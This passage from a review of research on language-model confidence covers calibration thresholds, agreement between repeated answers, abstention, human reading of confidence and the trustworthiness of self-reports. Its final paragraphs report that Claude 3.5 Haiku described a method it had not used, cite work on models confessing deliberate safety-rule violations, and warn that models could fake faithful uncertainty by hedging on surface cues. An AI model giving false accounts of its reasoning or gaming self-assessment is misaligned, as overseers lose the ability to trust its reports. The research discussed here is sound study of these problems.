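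Labelled examples can also show how far down the ranking a user can accept answers without exceeding a chosen error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compared a fixed threshold with one chosen from labelled examples to keep errors at or below 10%. With the fixed threshold, Gemma-3-4B answered 90% of a set of difficult school science questions and got 19% of those answers wrong. With the chosen threshold, its error rate fell to 5%, but it answered only 29% of the questions. The more accurate Qwen3-4B answered 85% with the chosen threshold, at an error rate of 7%.

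Guaranteeing a limit on the error rate takes many labelled examples. When Yao and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each language at the point where errors reached 5% on half of their data, errors on the other half exceeded 5% about half the time, as we should expect when a threshold is set exactly at the limit. They then required 90% statistical confidence that the true error rate was no higher than 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, they could find a threshold that met this requirement in 63% of cases for Microsoft's service, 55% for Perplexity's and only 11% for OpenAI's.

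### Asking again and allowing no answer

When labelled examples are scarce, a user can check a model's stated confidence by asking the same question several times. If the stated confidence is 95% but the model gives three different answers in five attempts, that confidence is too high. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of agreement between repeated answers to calibrate confidence without labelled answers. When the method was transferred between languages on a set of maths problems, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' answer probabilities. It also did better than those probabilities when transferred between sets of factual questions.

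Checking whether repeated answers agree does not catch errors that a model makes consistently. Grimbly sampled ten answers to each question and found that agreement between them did not solve the problem for African-language questions. In three models tested with both 10 and 40 samples, no level of agreement brought errors down to the English rate. The models gave a single letter without written reasoning, so the attempts may have had little chance to differ in useful ways. Agreement might work better when each attempt is a separate solution to a problem.

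The other way is to let the model decline to answer. This avoids a false number, but the experiments on abstention showed that a small change in wording can make a model decline almost everything or almost nothing. Declining may also reflect the same readiness to commit to an answer that Kumaran found in stated confidence, and if so, it isn't an independent check. A user can test for this by giving the model questions with known answers and counting both the right answers it withholds and the wrong ones it gives.

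### How people read a model's confidence

Even accurate confidence helps only if people use it well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations, but not its answer probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants greatly overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions.

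Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own answer probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and specialists might have noticed more of the errors.

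Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Changing the opening words to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" strongly affected their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which this wording happened to match the model's answer probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, and someone who realises that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one.

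The strong effect of wording is a risk when confidence errors depend on the task. A person who learns on easy questions that "I am sure" is reliable may give it the same weight on hard ones. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this, because participants did not get a series of easy questions followed by hard ones.

Later experiments found smaller effects from displays of certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system that showed high or low certainty. Without an explanation, they rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a model's answers, including marks on single words and a rating for the whole answer. The format did not significantly change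 people's confidence in the model, but it did affect their confidence in their own final answers, which a designer who measures only trust in the model could miss.

People may also disagree about what the number means. Most interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred a percentage to a label such as "high", especially for questions about health or money. But several gave conflicting interpretations of AI confidence within a single interview, and many wanted to know how the system had produced the number. A percentage seems to mean the same thing on every task, so a display would be more informative if it also showed how often the model had been right on similar questions when it gave that number.

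### Self-reports without an answer key

Models also report things that we can't check against a list of correct answers. A model might say that it recommended a flat because of the rent, or that it finds a request unpleasant. If its confidence is well calibrated on factual questions, should we give more weight to these reports?

There is a reasonable argument that accurate confidence reports should make us trust a model's other self-reports more. A model whose confidence is high on its right answers and low on its wrong ones is apparently turning information about its own state into accurate words. The same network produces its other self-reports, so its success on the reports we can check gives some support to the ones we can't. We reason the same way when we confirm several details of a witness's story and then believe the rest.

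Some evidence suggests that models have other kinds of self-knowledge. Steyvers and Peters describe models that predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted another model's, and models that could describe a preference for risk they had acquired in training, even though the training examples never stated it. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5, but not GPT-4o, was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision.

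The counterargument is that a model's calibration can come from knowledge about the questions rather than about itself. A model can learn that answers to questions about obscure people or long calculations are often wrong, just as a teacher can predict which exam questions students will fail. LifeEval, for instance, may require no self-knowledge. Developers can also train confidence directly against known answers, but they have no such answers for a model's reasons or feelings. A model can also be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

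Good calibration is weaker evidence of self-knowledge the more often models without self-knowledge are also well calibrated. As an invented example, suppose we think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to report its reasons accurately, and that 90% of models that can are well calibrated on facts, compared with 70% of those that can't. Learning that this model is well calibrated then raises the probability that it can report its reasons accurately from 50% to only 56%, so calibration is relevant but weak evidence here.

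A defender of the first argument can reply that some tests rule out the easy explanations. If a model predicts its own mistakes better than an outside observer who has the same questions and record of its past answers, the difficulty of the questions can't explain its success. That would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a low calibration error. But it would only be evidence about mistakes, and access to one part of a model's workings needn't extend to others. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models could report some patterns in their internal activity, but only a small part of it. Models could also sometimes identify a concept that researchers had inserted, but this ability was fragile.

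A model can also be reliable in one kind of self-report and unreliable in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to an addition problem but described a method it had not used. Yona and colleagues cite a study by Joglekar and others that trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken safety rules. The models did not become similarly able to report their factual errors. Yona and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't confess to these errors because nothing inside them marked the errors as wrong. These models reported their conduct better than their factual errors, while Haiku got the fact right and its conduct wrong, but both cases are reasons not to treat honesty about oneself as a single skill.

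Yona and colleagues propose a kind of report they call faithful uncertainty, in which a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it would give the same answer, whether or not that answer is true. Researchers can test this by asking the same question many times and comparing the model's stated confidence with how often its answers agree. Liu and colleagues report that leading models largely fail this test, but that telling them they are good at judging themselves and rewarding accurate self-assessment in training both help. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to imitate the style of faithful uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

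Researchers can build a similar answer key for some reports about reasons. If a model's report gives rent twice the weight of travel time, they can offer the model hundreds of pairs of flats, estimate the two weights from its choices and compare them with the report. For reports about feelings, they can change a pattern of internal activity and see whether the report changes. A change would show that the report depends on something inside the model, but not that a word such as "unpleasant" describes it correctly.
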